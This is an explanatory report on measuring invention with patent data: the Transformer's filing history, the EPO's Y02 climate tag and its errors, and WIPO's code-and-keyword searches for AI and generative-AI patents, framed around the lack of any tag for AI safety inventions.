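# Patent classification of AI inventions and the missing category for safety

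## How patents are published, classified and counted

A patent gives its owner the right, normally for 20 years, to stop others from using an invention. In return, the inventor must publicly describe the invention in enough detail for other specialists to understand it and develop it further. Patent offices date these descriptions, sort them by technical field and attach the applicant's name, so researchers have long used them to measure inventive activity. Thomas and Murdick (2020) note in *Patents and Artificial Intelligence*, a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that one advantage of patents over research spending figures is that they measure what research produces rather than what goes into it.

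Climate policymakers make heavy use of such data. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and related rights, studied patents on trucks and other heavy road vehicles. According to WIPO's *Executive summary*, the share of those patents that concern decarbonization rose from around 7% in 2000 to about 20% in 2024, and the yearly number of such inventions rose from around 1,200 to almost 15,400. In its *Key findings*, WIPO interprets the rising share as "a clear shift in research priorities." About 94% of the sector still runs on fossil fuels, so the shift in patents has come well before a similar shift in the vehicles on the road.

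To find out whether invention in artificial intelligence is moving toward safety, a government could try to measure patents on making AI safer as a share of all AI patents, as with clean technology. It would need a dependable way to identify both groups in the data. Patent offices attach an official tag, Y02, to documents on clean technology, but they have no such tag for AI safety. The companies that train the most capable models also patent little. A more basic question is what exactly a researcher counts when counting patents.

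### One invention from filing to grant

The Transformer, the neural network design behind most of today's language models, is a convenient example because its patent history is long and public. Google's researchers made their first filing, a US provisional application, on May 23, 2017. A provisional application secures a date without starting an examination. That date became the invention's priority date, and work from before it counts against the invention's novelty. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which describes the same design, came out twenty days later. In many countries, inventors who publish before filing lose the right to a patent.

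Exactly one year after the first filing, Google filed an international application under the Patent Cooperation Treaty, which lets an applicant seek protection in many countries through a single filing. The application became public on November 29, 2018, which was the usual timing. WIPO's *Appendix* on patent methods explains that offices generally keep an application confidential until they publish it 18 months after its earliest priority date. Anyone following AI only through patents would have learned of the Transformer 17 months after readers of the paper did. Because of this delay, a count made in December 2026 includes very little that inventors first filed after June 2025.

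The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) does not publish an application early if the applicant, when filing, asks it not to and certifies that they will not later file in a country, or under a treaty, that requires 18-month publication. Such an application becomes public only if a patent is granted, so counts of pre-grant publications (applications made public before any decision on them) miss some US inventions.

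An examiner then checks whether the invention is new, useful and non-obvious, and whether it is the kind of thing that can legally be patented. Thomas and Murdick describe this process as an extended negotiation, in which the applicant and examiner argue over the wording until they reach an acceptable version or fail to. Applicants with AI inventions face a particular difficulty in the United States, where the law treats algorithms and mathematical relationships as abstract ideas. Since the Supreme Court's 2014 *Alice* ruling, running an abstract idea on an ordinary computer has not been enough to qualify for a patent. The applicant has to show something more, such as an improvement in how a machine works.

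Google received its first US patent on the Transformer on October 22, 2019, less than 11 months after the application was published. According to the Canadian record, Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues' *Patent 3144674 Summary* (2023), Google requested examination of one of its Canadian applications only in December 2021, and the patent issued in October 2023. Such delays are ordinary. In 2020 the average US application took just under two years from filing to grant, and applicants in China could wait up to three years before requesting an examination. A chart of grants by year therefore reflects patent offices' workloads and applicants' tactics as well as when inventions were made.

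### What a researcher can learn from each part

Many studies rely on patent abstracts because they are short and easy to search, but the claims define what a patent protects. Claims are numbered statements of what the owner may stop others from doing, and they can reach well beyond the abstract. The Canadian patent's English abstract describes an encoder, the part of the network that reads an input. Claim 21 includes no encoder and covers generating a sequence step by step from the network's own earlier outputs. Most language models now generate text this way, but a search limited to abstracts would not find this method in the Canadian patent.

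Inventors usually state what an invention is for in the description, which comes between the abstract and the claims. The US patent *Attention-Based Sequence Transduction Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2020) states that its network can train faster than earlier designs, because more of the work can be done in parallel, and that it translates more accurately. Claims seldom contain such statements, so a researcher who wants to separate safety from other aims has to look for them in the description.

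Citations connect the invention to earlier work. The front page of that US patent lists about thirty research papers and a single US patent document, the inventors' own earlier application. Asterisks mark the six papers that the examiner cited. European search reports also grade each citation with a letter. The European Patent Office's *Attention-Based Sequence Transduction Neural Networks* (2023), a record of one of Google's European applications, lists a 2016 paper on attention with an A, for general background. In a sister application with an identical abstract, the office lists the same paper with an I, which means the document by itself casts doubt on whether the invention was inventive enough. The difference probably comes from the applications' claims, and a simple count of citations would miss it.

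Researchers also count how often later patents cite an earlier one, as a rough sign of its influence. These citations take years to accumulate, so the counts are of little use for judging recent inventions.

### Codes and tags

Examiners give every application one or more classification codes so that they and later examiners can find it. WIPO administers the worldwide scheme, the International Patent Classification (IPC). The Cooperative Patent Classification (CPC), which the European Patent Office and the USPTO run jointly, extends the IPC with finer divisions. The European Patent Office puts the CPC's size at about 250,000 entries in nine sections. The codes are mainly for searching, but WIPO's *Guide to the International Patent Classification* (2026) also lists statistics on technological development among the IPC's purposes.

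Both systems are hierarchies. The table shows the branch that leads to the Transformer, with plain-language versions of the titles in WIPO's *G06N Computing Arrangements Based on Specific Computational Models* (2025).

| Code | What it covers |
|---|---|
| G | Physics |
| G06 | Computers and calculation |
| G06N | Computing that relies on particular kinds of model |
| G06N 3/00 | Models that imitate biology |
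| G06N 3/02 | Neural networks |
| G06N 3/04 | The structure of a network, such as how its units connect |
| G06N 3/045 | Several networks joined together |

G06N is the nearest thing to an AI section in either system, but it also covers quantum computing (G06N 10/00) and leaves out much applied AI. The USPTO's *CPC Definition* (2026) places an invention that merely uses a neural network, without describing the network itself, only in the field where it is applied. For example, a system that reads X-rays with a standard network goes under medical imaging and may have no G06N code.

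Examiners do not always agree on which codes to assign. For the Transformer, the European and US offices chose G06N 3/045, whose official definition names transformers and GPT-3 as examples. The Korean office's codes include G06N 3/044, which covers recurrent networks, although the inventors present the absence of recurrence as their main advance. The classification scheme also changes. G06N 3/045 entered the IPC only in January 2023, so the US patent of 2020 carried other codes on its front page. A further revision, WIPO's *IPC 2027.01*, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Researchers who rely on codes therefore have to state which version they used.

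Under the *Guide to the IPC* (2022), the code that best represents the invention comes first, followed by codes for additional information. This primary code records what the invention is in technical terms, while a cross-sectional tag marks a theme that runs across many technical fields. The notes to section Y of the CPC, *General Tagging of New Technological Developments*, allow the Y02 climate tag only on documents that already have a code elsewhere, and the tag never replaces that code. A truck battery, for example, is still classified among electrical inventions but also gets a climate tag. AI safety inventions are similarly spread across technical fields. One method for exposing a network's reasoning might be classified under image analysis and another under credit scoring, and their primary codes would not link them.

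### Four ways to count one invention

The European Patent Office lists 62 publications from 40 Transformer applications, including 23 grants (leaving aside Spanish and Polish translations of the European patent). They all go back to the same first filings in 2017, and for most purposes they are one invention. Researchers therefore group patent documents into families. A patent family is all the documents, in any country, that protect one invention, and it counts once. WIPO uses the strict version, the simple family, in which every document has the same priority date or combination of priority dates. It assigns each family to the year of its first publication. An international family has publications in two or more jurisdictions.

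The owner of one hypothetical invention applies for a patent in the United States, Germany, Japan, South Korea and China. All five offices publish the application, and three grant a patent. The owner of a second hypothetical invention applies only in China and obtains a patent there.

| What the researcher counts | First invention | Second invention |
|---|---|---|
| Published applications | 5 | 1 |
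| Grants | 3 | 1 |
| Patent families | 1 | 1 |
| International families | 1 | 0 |

Depending on the row, the first invention counts five times as much as the second, three times as much, or the same, or it is the only one counted. The choice of what to count has large effects in real data. The AI database behind Thomas and Murdick's primer holds 287,532 documents, which belong to 155,770 families, and 56,677 of the documents are grants. The choice also affects country rankings. In 2016 Chinese applicants took about 4% of their applications overseas, against more than 40% for US applicants, so a ranking by international families favors the United States and a ranking by applications favors China.

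Filing abroad costs money, so an international family suggests that the owner expected the invention to be worth something. A grant shows that the application passed an examination. Families are the natural unit for the government's question, because a share of inventions should not rise when a company files the same invention in more countries.

### Precision and recall

Any method for picking out AI patents or safety patents selects some irrelevant documents and misses some relevant ones. Precision is the share of selected documents that are relevant. Recall is the share of relevant documents that the method selects.

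Suppose four of ten patents concern AI safety. A keyword search selects five of the ten, including three of the four on safety. Its precision is 3 out of 5, or 60%, and its recall is 3 out of 4, or 75%. A looser search that selected all ten would have 100% recall but only 40% precision. A stricter one that selected a single correct patent would have 100% precision but only 25% recall. Tightening a search usually raises precision and lowers recall.

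A researcher who knows both figures can estimate the true number of patents by multiplying the number selected by precision and dividing by recall. Here that gives 5 × 0.60 ÷ 0.75, or 4. Without this correction, a change in recall can look like a change in the number of patents. Suppose that 100 safety patents appear every year and precision stays at 80%, but recall rises from 40% to 80% because inventors settle on a common vocabulary. The search then selects 50 patents in the first year and 100 in the last, so the raw count doubles even though the number of safety patents hasn't changed.

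Rare categories are especially hard to search for accurately. If 100 patents in 10,000 concern safety, a search might find 75 of them and wrongly select just 2% of the rest. Two percent of 9,900 is 198, so the search returns 273 patents, and only 27% of them concern safety. Recall is even harder to measure for a rare category, because someone has to read a large sample of the patents the search left out to find the few it missed.

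### What counts as a safety invention

Precision and recall can be measured only after someone defines which inventions count. Here, a safety-relevant AI invention is one whose stated purpose is to make an AI system more controllable, understandable, reliable or resistant to misuse. A capability invention is one whose stated purpose is to make an AI system perform more tasks, or perform them better or more cheaply. The Transformer is a capability invention by this definition because its inventors say it improves speed and accuracy.

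A reader can check a patent's stated purpose against its text, but applicants write that text partly for the examiner. The US rules on abstract ideas give them a reason to present a method as a technical improvement, whatever its other uses. Some safety work may therefore appear in the data as performance improvements.

Some inventions also fit both definitions. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI note that further training on human preferences (people's judgments of which answers are better) has made language models both more capable and safer. If 4 AI patents in 100 serve safety alone and another 6 serve both safety and capability, the safety share is 4% or 10%, depending on whether the researcher counts the 6 as safety patents.

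Safety has a narrow and a broad sense. The narrow sense covers the control and alignment of advanced AI, which means keeping highly capable systems under human direction and getting them to pursue the goals people intend. One example is a method for detecting that a model is deceiving its overseers. The broad sense adds fairness, privacy, security and reliability. It includes a correction for bias in a lending model, or a driver-assistance system that still recognizes a stop sign with stickers on it. These additional inventions concern products already on sale in many industries, and they could raise a broad count for years without any change in work on controlling advanced AI.

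## The Y02 tag for climate technologies

Twenty years ago, clean technologies were as scattered across patent classes as AI safety inventions are now. Solar cells were among semiconductor devices, wind turbines among engines, and insulation among building materials, so officials had no single code for counting the world's clean inventions. The European Patent Office (EPO) responded by adding a new layer of codes, Y02, on top of the old ones. Researchers now use Y02 more than almost any other method of counting green patents, and they have also documented its faults.

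### How the EPO built the tag

The tag came out of a project on how patents affect the development and spread of clean energy technologies. IP-Watch's *New classification scheme for clean energy patents to facilitate technology transfer* (2009) reports that the project began by mapping the relevant technologies in energy, buildings, transport and industry. According to *Economic complexity and the sustainability transition* (2023), the EPO then created the Y02 class in 2011 with the United Nations Environment Programme and the International Centre for Trade and Sustainable Development, a Geneva think tank.

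Outside experts helped decide what counted as a climate technology. The EPO's *Climate change mitigation technologies* names the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, among the partners who defined the categories. The International Energy Agency (IEA) says it was also a partner. The EPO's 2016 guide, *Finding sustainable technologies in patents*, adds that the scheme draws on guidelines from the IPCC and the UN climate convention, so the office started from definitions that scientists and governments had already debated for years.

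The EPO's *Updates on Y02 and Y04S* explains that expert examiners designed search algorithms for each category, combining CPC codes, IPC codes and keywords. The office ran these searches over its whole collection, including old documents, and in 2016 it was tagging new publications in batches at least twice a year. Because the algorithms rely on other classification codes, the EPO had to revise them when the CPC replaced the office's earlier European scheme in January 2013.

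Since August 2022 the office has used AI to assign the tags. *AI-supported classification* (Held, 2024) reports that the AI assigns tags in 372 groups in Y02 and the related class Y04, updates them twice a week, and is easier to maintain than the earlier method. *CPC and Artificial Intelligence at the EPO* (Held, 2025) describes the process as "tagging on the fly."

Accounts differ on how Y02 tags were assigned before 2022. Khan, Bergquist and colleagues, in *WIPO IPC–Green Technology Concordance*, write that AI replaced manual tagging by examiners. The EPO says examiners designed searches that assigned the tags in bulk. If the EPO is right, even the earlier tags were not experts' judgments of individual patents, and researchers should expect the kinds of mistakes automated searches make.

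### What the tag covers

Y02 has eight subclasses. The EPO and the USPTO started with four when they launched the CPC in 2013 and added the rest later (Barbieri, Hötte and Persoon, 2025, *The evolving boundary of green technology*).

| Subclass | What it covers | In the CPC since |
|---|---|---|
| Y02A | Adapting to climate change | 2018 |
| Y02B | Buildings and household appliances | 2013 |
| Y02C | Capturing and storing greenhouse gases | 2013 |
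| Y02D | Computing and communications equipment that saves energy | 2018 |
| Y02E | Generating, transmitting and distributing energy | 2013 |
| Y02P | Industry and agriculture | 2015 |
| Y02T | Transport | 2013 |
| Y02W | Wastewater and solid waste | 2015 |

Most studies also include Y04S, a tag for smart grids, which are electricity networks that use data to balance supply and demand.

In 2016 the scheme had over 1,300 codes, and the EPO had applied them to more than 3 million of its 90 million documents. By February 2020 it had almost 2,000 codes (Ménière 2020, *EPO and climate change mitigation technologies*). In August 2020 the EPO deleted codes in all eight subclasses, which probably explains why Held counts only 372 groups.

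One document can have several Y02 tags in addition to its ordinary codes. Under the notes to the Cooperative Patent Classification, Y02D covers a processor that uses less electricity but not software that makes another machine use less. A program that cuts a factory's energy use would have to qualify under a different subclass, such as Y02P.

### How a heat pump gets its tag

Suppose a company applies for a patent on a heat pump that heats a home's water using less electricity than earlier models. An examiner assigns the application F25B 30/00, the IPC code for heat pumps. The code describes only the type of machine, so a less efficient heat pump would get the same one.

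The EPO's system then checks whether the application also fits a climate category. The 2016 guide puts heat pumps for domestic hot water under Y02B 30/00, which covers energy-efficient heating, ventilation and air conditioning. The application gets that tag and keeps its IPC code, F25B 30/00. Researchers can still find the invention among other heat pumps under the IPC code, and a search for Y02B also returns it, alongside LED lamps, insulating windows and elevators that recover energy.

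Ordinary codes can be a poor substitute for a tag even when they look like a good match. The EPO gives the example of capturing carbon dioxide by adsorption, in which the gas sticks to the surface of a solid. The closest ordinary code, B01D 53/62, covers the removal of carbon oxides by chemical or biological means, so a search on it leaves out adsorption and returns many patents about carbon monoxide. In the 2016 version of the scheme, a search on a single Y02 tag returned a few thousand documents on capturing carbon dioxide by adsorption.

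### What researchers have done with it

The simplest use of the tag is to track climate technologies' share of all inventions over time. In its annual report for 2015, the EPO stated that this share had grown from 2% to over 6% worldwide. The office took this as a sign that climate policies had helped to stimulate innovation.

Patent offices apply current codes to old documents, so researchers can also use the tag to find patents that predate concern about the climate. *The rise of science in low-carbon energy technologies* (2020) used Y02E tags to identify ten technologies, from wind power to nuclear fusion, and its data include patents granted before 1865.

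A researcher can also combine the tag with a patent's technical codes. *Green building blocks reveal the complex anatomy of climate change mitigation technologies* (2025) does this to link polluting technologies with the additions that would reduce their emissions. The resulting network shows which polluting technologies have only one known solution.

Patent examiners seem to benefit too. *Classification as Search Infrastructure* (Hötte, Barbieri and Jee, 2026) compares 6,419 US patents that received green tags at the 2013 launch with 6,419 matched green patents that had no launch tag but came from the same publication year and examining unit. Over the next two years, examiners cited the tagged patents sooner. At any given moment, a tagged patent that examiners had not yet cited was 25% more likely than an untagged one to receive its first examiner citation. The total number of examiner citations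 did not detectably change. Fewer than one in five of the US patents tagged at launch had a match, so the result may not apply to the rest.

Economists have used the tag to test whether a policy works. The rising share in the EPO's figures cannot establish this, because oil prices or falling costs could also have caused it. *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (Calel and Dechezleprêtre, 2016) examined the European Union's carbon market, which makes large industrial plants pay for their emissions. Whether a plant has to take part depends largely on its size, so the paper compared regulated companies with similar companies whose plants fell outside the rules. Using the EPO's Y02 category to identify low-carbon patents, it found that the market increased low-carbon patenting among regulated companies by as much as 10% without reducing their other patenting.

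Across Europe, low-carbon patenting increased by only about 1%, because regulated companies file a small share of the total. An official tag is valuable in a study like this partly because the researchers could not adjust the definition to get a stronger result.

### No official tag for dirty technology

The Y02 tag identifies climate technologies but not polluting ones. A patent without the tag may be for a coal boiler or for something unrelated to energy, such as a toothbrush. Anyone who wants to know whether inventors are moving away from polluting technology has to define that technology separately.

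Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, did this for the car industry. They selected both groups with IPC codes instead of Y02, counting patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and patents on internal combustion engines as dirty. Using data from 80 countries, they found that companies facing higher tax-inclusive fuel prices produced more clean inventions and fewer dirty ones. Companies also tended to stay with whichever kind they had worked on before. With only a clean tag, they could have measured the increase in clean patents but not the decrease in dirty ones.

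Fuel-saving engines are hard to classify under these definitions. The EPO's guide lists improved combustion-engine vehicles under Y02T, so a more efficient gasoline engine can qualify for a climate tag. In the study of carmakers, the same engine belongs to the dirty group, although the researchers also examined fuel-saving engine patents separately as "grey". Both choices are defensible, because a better engine lowers emissions per mile but may also keep gasoline cars competitive for longer.

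Bolton, Kacperczyk and Wiedemann (2023) studied companies worldwide using their own "brown" category. Companies with higher emissions did more brown research and less green research. The share of green research rose steadily, but a company's green patents did not predict lower emissions one, three or five years later, for the company or for others in its sector. A count of tagged patents measures what inventors are working on, which may not lead to lower emissions.

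The EPO needs a second category alongside Y02 to compare clean and dirty invention. In a 2021 study with the IEA, it reported that innovation over the previous decade had increased faster in low-carbon energy than in fossil fuels. Y02 could supply the data only for low-carbon energy.

### Crossing the tag with an AI label

A researcher can combine two existing labels to get a new category. In *The anatomy of Green AI technologies*, Emer, Mina and Vandin (2025) took all US patents granted from 1976 to 2023 with a Y02 or Y04S tag and kept those that the USPTO's Artificial Intelligence Patent Dataset (AIPD) also labels as AI. This gave them 63,326 "green AI" patents without any new searching or reading. Researchers can't use this method to identify AI safety patents without a safety tag.

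The researchers could then use the other patent data to analyze green AI patents by technology, owner and date. Transport was the most common green subclass, with 23.5% of the subclass assignments, followed by energy-saving computing with 18.5%. Among the AI categories, planning and control appeared in 57.7% of the patents and AI hardware in 38.6%. The ten largest owners held 34.2% of the patents from 1985–1990 but only 22.6% of those from 2015–2020. The number of green AI patents reached a record in 2023.

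Emer and colleagues also used a program to sort the abstracts into topics, some of which are surprising given the label. Data processing and memory management is by far the largest topic, with 27,435 patents. Many of these probably come from Y02D, which covers computing equipment that saves energy. Another 2,179 patents concern the control of combustion engines, and 2,286 concern medical treatments and the microbiome, the microbes that live in the human body. The researchers connect the medical group to the environmental footprint of healthcare, but most people would not think of these patents as green AI.

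A combined category also has the errors of both labels. If, among the patents with both labels, 80% of the AI labels and 80% of the climate tags were correct, and the errors were unrelated, only 64% of the patents would be green AI. Emer and colleagues did not check how many of their patents belong in the category, so the true figure is unknown.

### Wrong inclusions and omissions

Some wrongly included patents are easy to recognize. *The rise of science in low-carbon energy technologies* found old patents for milk churns among the hydroelectric patents, probably because a churn has a rotating paddle like a water wheel's. The researchers checked all the patents from before 1865 and the oldest for each technology. They found few unclear cases, which they left in the data.

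*Seeing Through Green* (2025) gives a much larger estimate of error. It examined about 12.4 million patents that were classed as green by at least one of three sources: the EPO's tags, WIPO's IPC Green Inventory and a list from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The researchers asked a language model for typical environmental expressions, used a small neural network to find related ones, and searched the patents' titles and abstracts for the resulting vocabulary. Only 18.5% of the patents counted as "true" green.

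The 81.5% figure covers all three sources together, and the other two include whole technical classes, so it is not the share of Y02 tags that are wrong. The test also depends on how inventors write. A patent for an electric-car battery would fail if its abstract described only electrodes and voltages. The result is better evidence that the three sources are broad than that any one of them is inaccurate. *Seeing Through Green* criticizes Y02 more directly, on the grounds that the EPO does not publish the keywords and search terms behind the tags. Outsiders therefore cannot reproduce the tagging or trace an error to its cause.

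Omissions are harder to find. The largest known group arose because Y02 exists only in the CPC, which many patent offices were slow to adopt or still do not use. Barbieri and colleagues measured the effect by comparing the 2019 and 2023 editions of PATSTAT, the EPO's worldwide patent database, for inventions first filed between 1980 and 2016, which both editions should have covered. The 2023 edition had about 176,000 green patent families that were missing from the earlier one, mostly from Japan, China and South Korea. Anyone who ranked countries with the 2019 data would have underestimated all three.

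### A definition that keeps changing

About 152,000 other patent families were in both editions but had no Y02 tag in 2019 and at least one in 2023. They make up 9.2% of the green families in the comparison. The corresponding reclassification rate for patents in general is 2.2%. The largest group of newly green patents concerns energy storage, such as batteries and fuel cells. The EPO tagged these existing inventions after revising its view of what a climate technology is.

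The revisions affect recent years most. Among inventions first filed in 2016, more than 16% of the green families got their tag through reclassification. A researcher using the older edition would have seen weaker growth in green patenting than one using the newer edition. A single new subclass can also have a large effect. When Winnink (2018) asked in *Update of TLS224_appln_cpc?* about incomplete Y02 tags in the database, EPO support staff replied that the new codes for climate adaptation already covered 405,011 documents.

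Researchers often narrow the count further, to inventions that seem valuable. Barbieri and colleagues tried several common filters on both editions and found that the filters made more difference than either the new definitions or the late arrivals.

| Green patent families first filed 1980–2016 | 2019 edition | 2023 edition |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,412,363 | 1,814,580 |
| Cited by a later patent | 794,349 | 1,046,702 |
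| Filed in more than one jurisdiction | 348,302 | 497,510 |
| Filed in Europe, the US and Japan | 75,469 | 122,563 |

These choices can reverse a conclusion. Several studies had reported that green invention began to decline around 2012, and economists proposed explanations such as cheap shale gas and low carbon prices. One of them counted only inventions with applications in at least two jurisdictions, and found that they grew 10% a year until 2012 and then fell 6% a year. In the newer data, Barbieri and colleagues found that the same kind of count slowed only slightly after 2012 and rose again from about 2015. They found rapid growth without a filter or with the citation filter.

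Part of the apparent decline came from a time lag in the data. A company may file at home in 2016 and abroad in 2018, and the invention does not count as international until the foreign application appears in the database. Counts for recent years are therefore low in every new edition and recover in later ones. The count from the filter for Europe, the US and Japan together, however, did not recover even in the 2023 edition.

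Revisions also affect the examiners who rely on the codes. Hötte and colleagues found that after the August 2020 overhaul, examiners were slower to cite patents that had gained a green code. The rate of first citations was 13% lower than for comparable patents whose codes stayed the same. The rate was 14% higher for patents that lost a redundant green code but kept another. The researchers suggest that with extra codes, examiners have to choose between more search routes and relearn where things are. The evidence on deleted codes is less reliable, because those patents already differed somewhat from the comparison group before the overhaul. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a more detailed tag is always better.

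### Rival lists of green technology

Y02 is the best-known green classification, but not the only one. WIPO's IPC Green Inventory, from 2010, lists the places in the IPC where a searcher can expect to find environmentally sound technology. The OECD's ENV-TECH list covers more than 80 fields of environmental technology. It relies mainly on classification codes and adds keywords for some fields. China and Japan also have their own inventories.

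Khan and colleagues compared the EPO, OECD and WIPO classifications using patents from 2021 to 2023. Together the three classified 2.4 million patent families as green, but only 11.3% of these were green under all three. WIPO's inventory alone accounted for 35.2%, and the EPO's tags alone for 26.5%.

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in coverage. Patents filed only at offices outside the CPC may never get a Y02 tag, while nearly all patents have IPC codes. An earlier comparison by Favot and colleagues (2023) was limited to Italian applicants at the EPO, where coverage should not be a problem. The overlap was higher, but still only 22.4%.

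The rest comes from different purposes and definitions. WIPO designed its inventory to help people search, so it includes broad codes that bring in many irrelevant patents. The lists agree on solar panels, wind turbines and electric cars, but differ on how much of biofuels, rail transport and efficient appliances to include. Some users do not consider nuclear power green at all. Technical improvements would not settle whether it is, because the answer depends on how people weigh low emissions against radioactive waste and safety.

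WIPO has responded with another list, this one for statistics. It has 36 fields and gives priority to technologies that at least two of the existing classifications include. It uses only IPC codes, which anyone can look up and apply. To test it, Khan and colleagues had an AI model read 100 random patents from each field. In most fields, between 70% and almost 100% of the patents were relevant. Eight fields scored below 70%, and WIPO revised their codes. The test measured precision but not recall.

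The share of inventions counted as green depends on which list is used. The EPO's 2015 report put climate technologies at just over 6% of the world's inventions. Under WIPO's new list, which also includes areas such as air pollution control and water treatment, the green share was at least 13.3% in every year from 2003 to 2023, and it was 18.2% in 2023.

The lists can differ even on a technology they all accept. WIPO's new list includes the whole of F25B 30/00, so every heat pump counts as green. To be tagged under Y02B 30/00, a heat pump is supposed to offer some gain in efficiency. WIPO's count is easier for others to reproduce, while the EPO's is closer to what a climate policymaker wants to know, if the tagging works as intended.

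## Finding AI patents with codes and keywords: the WIPO approach

AI has no official tag like Y02, so anyone counting AI inventions has to design a search. WIPO published one in 2019, and several later searches build on it. Like WIPO's list of green technologies, it uses public classification codes, but it also uses AI keywords.

WIPO (2019) developed the search for *Technology Trends 2019: Artificial Intelligence*, one of the first systematic studies of invention across the field. The report treats AI mainly as learning systems, meaning machines that get better at tasks people usually perform, with little or no human help. It covers systems built for individual tasks and mentions artificial general intelligence, which could perform any intellectual task a person can, only in passing because it was not yet technically possible. Much AI safety research in the narrow sense concerns highly capable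 general systems, so WIPO had little reason to give that research a category.

### How the search works

To divide AI into topics, WIPO's team started with the subject headings of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists. They added newer topics such as deep learning, because the association had last revised its headings in 2012. They then collected codes and keywords for each topic from earlier studies, existing hierarchies of terms and the web. This gave them several hundred codes from the IPC, the CPC and Japan's classification, plus a long list of keywords.

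The team ran the search on a commercial database that covers more than 100 patent authorities. They checked samples of the results by hand and with a text-mining tool. As of March 2018, they had found 339,828 AI patent families, about 0.6% of all families in the database. More than half dated from 2013 or later.

WIPO's *PATENTSCOPE Artificial Intelligence Index* offers an equivalent search in WIPO's own patent database and lists the codes and phrases it uses. Some codes are enough by themselves to qualify a document as AI, such as F02D 41/1405, which covers engine control with a neural network. Phrases such as "machine learning" and "random forest" count only when the document also has a code from an accompanying list.

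A patent for an engine controller with the code F02D 41/1405 therefore qualifies even if its text never mentions AI. A patent for a heart monitor qualifies if it mentions machine learning and an examiner has given it A61B 5/00, a medical measurement code on the accompanying list. A patent for a milking machine that mentions machine learning but has only agricultural codes does not qualify.

WIPO requires a code because many of the phrases, such as "clustering" and "embedding", also have meanings outside AI. But this safeguard is weak in places. The phrases include "banking", and the accompanying codes include all of G06Q, which covers business methods. Taken literally, those two entries would match an ordinary payment system with no AI. Some of the codes that qualify a patent without a phrase are also broad. G06K 9/00, for instance, covers many kinds of image recognition, including systems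 that read fingerprints or printed text.

### Three ways to sort the results

WIPO sorts AI patents along three axes. Techniques are the mathematical methods, such as machine learning or fuzzy logic. Functional applications are what the methods do, such as recognizing speech or interpreting images. Application fields are the industries and disciplines that use them. Each category has its own search phrases and usually its own classification codes. The table shows some of these for one category on each axis.

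| Axis | Category | Phrases | Codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | Neural networks | neural network, perceptron, backpropagation | G06N 3/02, G10L 15/16 |
| Functional application | Speech recognition | speech recognition, speech-to-text, dictation | G10L 15/00 |
| Application field | Cybersecurity | malware, intrusion detection, vulnerab | G06F 21/50, H04L 63/14 |

The shortened form "vulnerab" matches both "vulnerable" and "vulnerability". Some categories have no codes. For reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, the search relies entirely on keywords such as "reinforcement" and "apprenticeship".

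One invention can be classified on every axis. A camera that uses deep learning to detect when a driver is falling asleep belongs under deep learning, computer vision and transportation. In the 2019 data, nearly 70% of AI inventions combined at least two categories. Machine learning appeared in more than a third of the families. Computer vision appeared in 49%, probably in part because the image-recognition codes are broad. About 38% of the families mentioned no application field.

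### Adaptations in Japan and at the OECD

The Japan Patent Office's *Recent Trends in AI-related Inventions* (2024) adapts WIPO's lists to Japanese applications. The office distinguishes inventions in AI itself from inventions that apply AI to something else, and looks for them in three ways.

| How an application qualifies | Applications filed 1988–2022 |
|---|---|
| It has the core AI code, G06N | 25,937 |
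| It has a code for AI applied in a particular field | 29,305 |
| It uses an AI keyword in its abstract, its statement of the problem or its description of the solution | 57,845 |
| Any of these | 82,351 |

The codes for applied AI can be very specific. One covers water heaters with fuzzy or neural-network control.

The codes account for at most 55,242 of the 82,351 applications, assuming no application had both kinds of code. At least 27,109, or a third, were therefore found by keywords alone. Another 24,506 have a relevant code but none of the keywords in the parts searched. Using only codes or only keywords would therefore miss a large part of the total. Relying on G06N alone would miss even more, since only about 3,000 of the roughly 10,300 AI applications filed in 2022 had that code. The office did not read the documents, so its figures do not show how many of them concern AI.

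Japanese applications have a separate passage on the problem the invention is meant to solve, and the office includes that passage in its keyword search. The passage would be a useful place to look for safety inventions, since their stated purpose defines them. But the office's keywords are all names of AI methods and systems, and none concerns safety.

Keyword lists need regular updating. By late 2024 the Japanese list included ChatGPT, large language models and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before answering. WIPO's index has none of these terms. The OECD's *Identifying emerging AI technologies using patent data* (2025) combines CPC codes with keywords and phrases, and uses a semi-automated procedure to add new vocabulary to earlier lists, particularly from generative AI. The OECD also has experts check the result.

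Searching for new AI terms can easily return the wrong patents. "Transformer", for example, is also a common piece of electrical equipment. The Japan Patent Office therefore searches for the word only among applications that it has already identified as AI and that were filed on or after June 12, 2017, when the paper on the Transformer came out.

### WIPO's generative AI reports

WIPO concluded in its *Patent Landscape Report* (2024) that codes and keywords were no longer enough to find patents in the newest part of the field, generative AI, meaning systems that produce content such as text or images. Patent offices create new codes only after a technology has become popular, and applicants take time to settle on terms for it, so generative AI did not yet have a proper class of its own. Keywords cannot easily separate "an image generated by AI" from the use of AI somewhere in an image-processing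 system. Keyword searches can also return patents for 3D printers and cameras that merely use AI at some stage.

WIPO therefore worked in two stages. The team first collected as many candidate patents as possible. They searched for general terms such as "generative AI" and for five specific types of model. They also gave 97 short descriptions, such as "generative artificial intelligence for drug creation," to an AI search tool from the analytics company EconSight. They then trained BERT, a language model from Google, to remove patents that were not about generative AI. In a test on a sample, BERT had a precision of 80% and a recall of 90%.

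On those figures, the roughly 14,000 families classed as generative AI and published in 2023 would correspond to about 12,400 actual generative AI families. The real number could be higher, because the test measured only how well BERT sorted patents, not how many relevant ones the initial searches had missed.

WIPO sorted the results by type of model, type of data (which it calls the mode) and application. Most of the 21 applications were carried over from the 2019 application fields. WIPO's *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026) extends the count to 2025. The number of new generative AI families doubled from 18,862 in 2024 to 37,808 in 2025. That was about 8.7% of the more than 435,000 AI families published in 2025, up from 6.1% in 2023.

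| Type of model | Families published in 2023 | Families published in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Large language models | 881 | about 14,100 |
| Generative adversarial networks | 2,370 | 5,245 |
| Diffusion models | 441 | nearly 4,000 |
| Variational autoencoders | 562 | about 2,370 |
| Autoregressive models | 126 | 557 |

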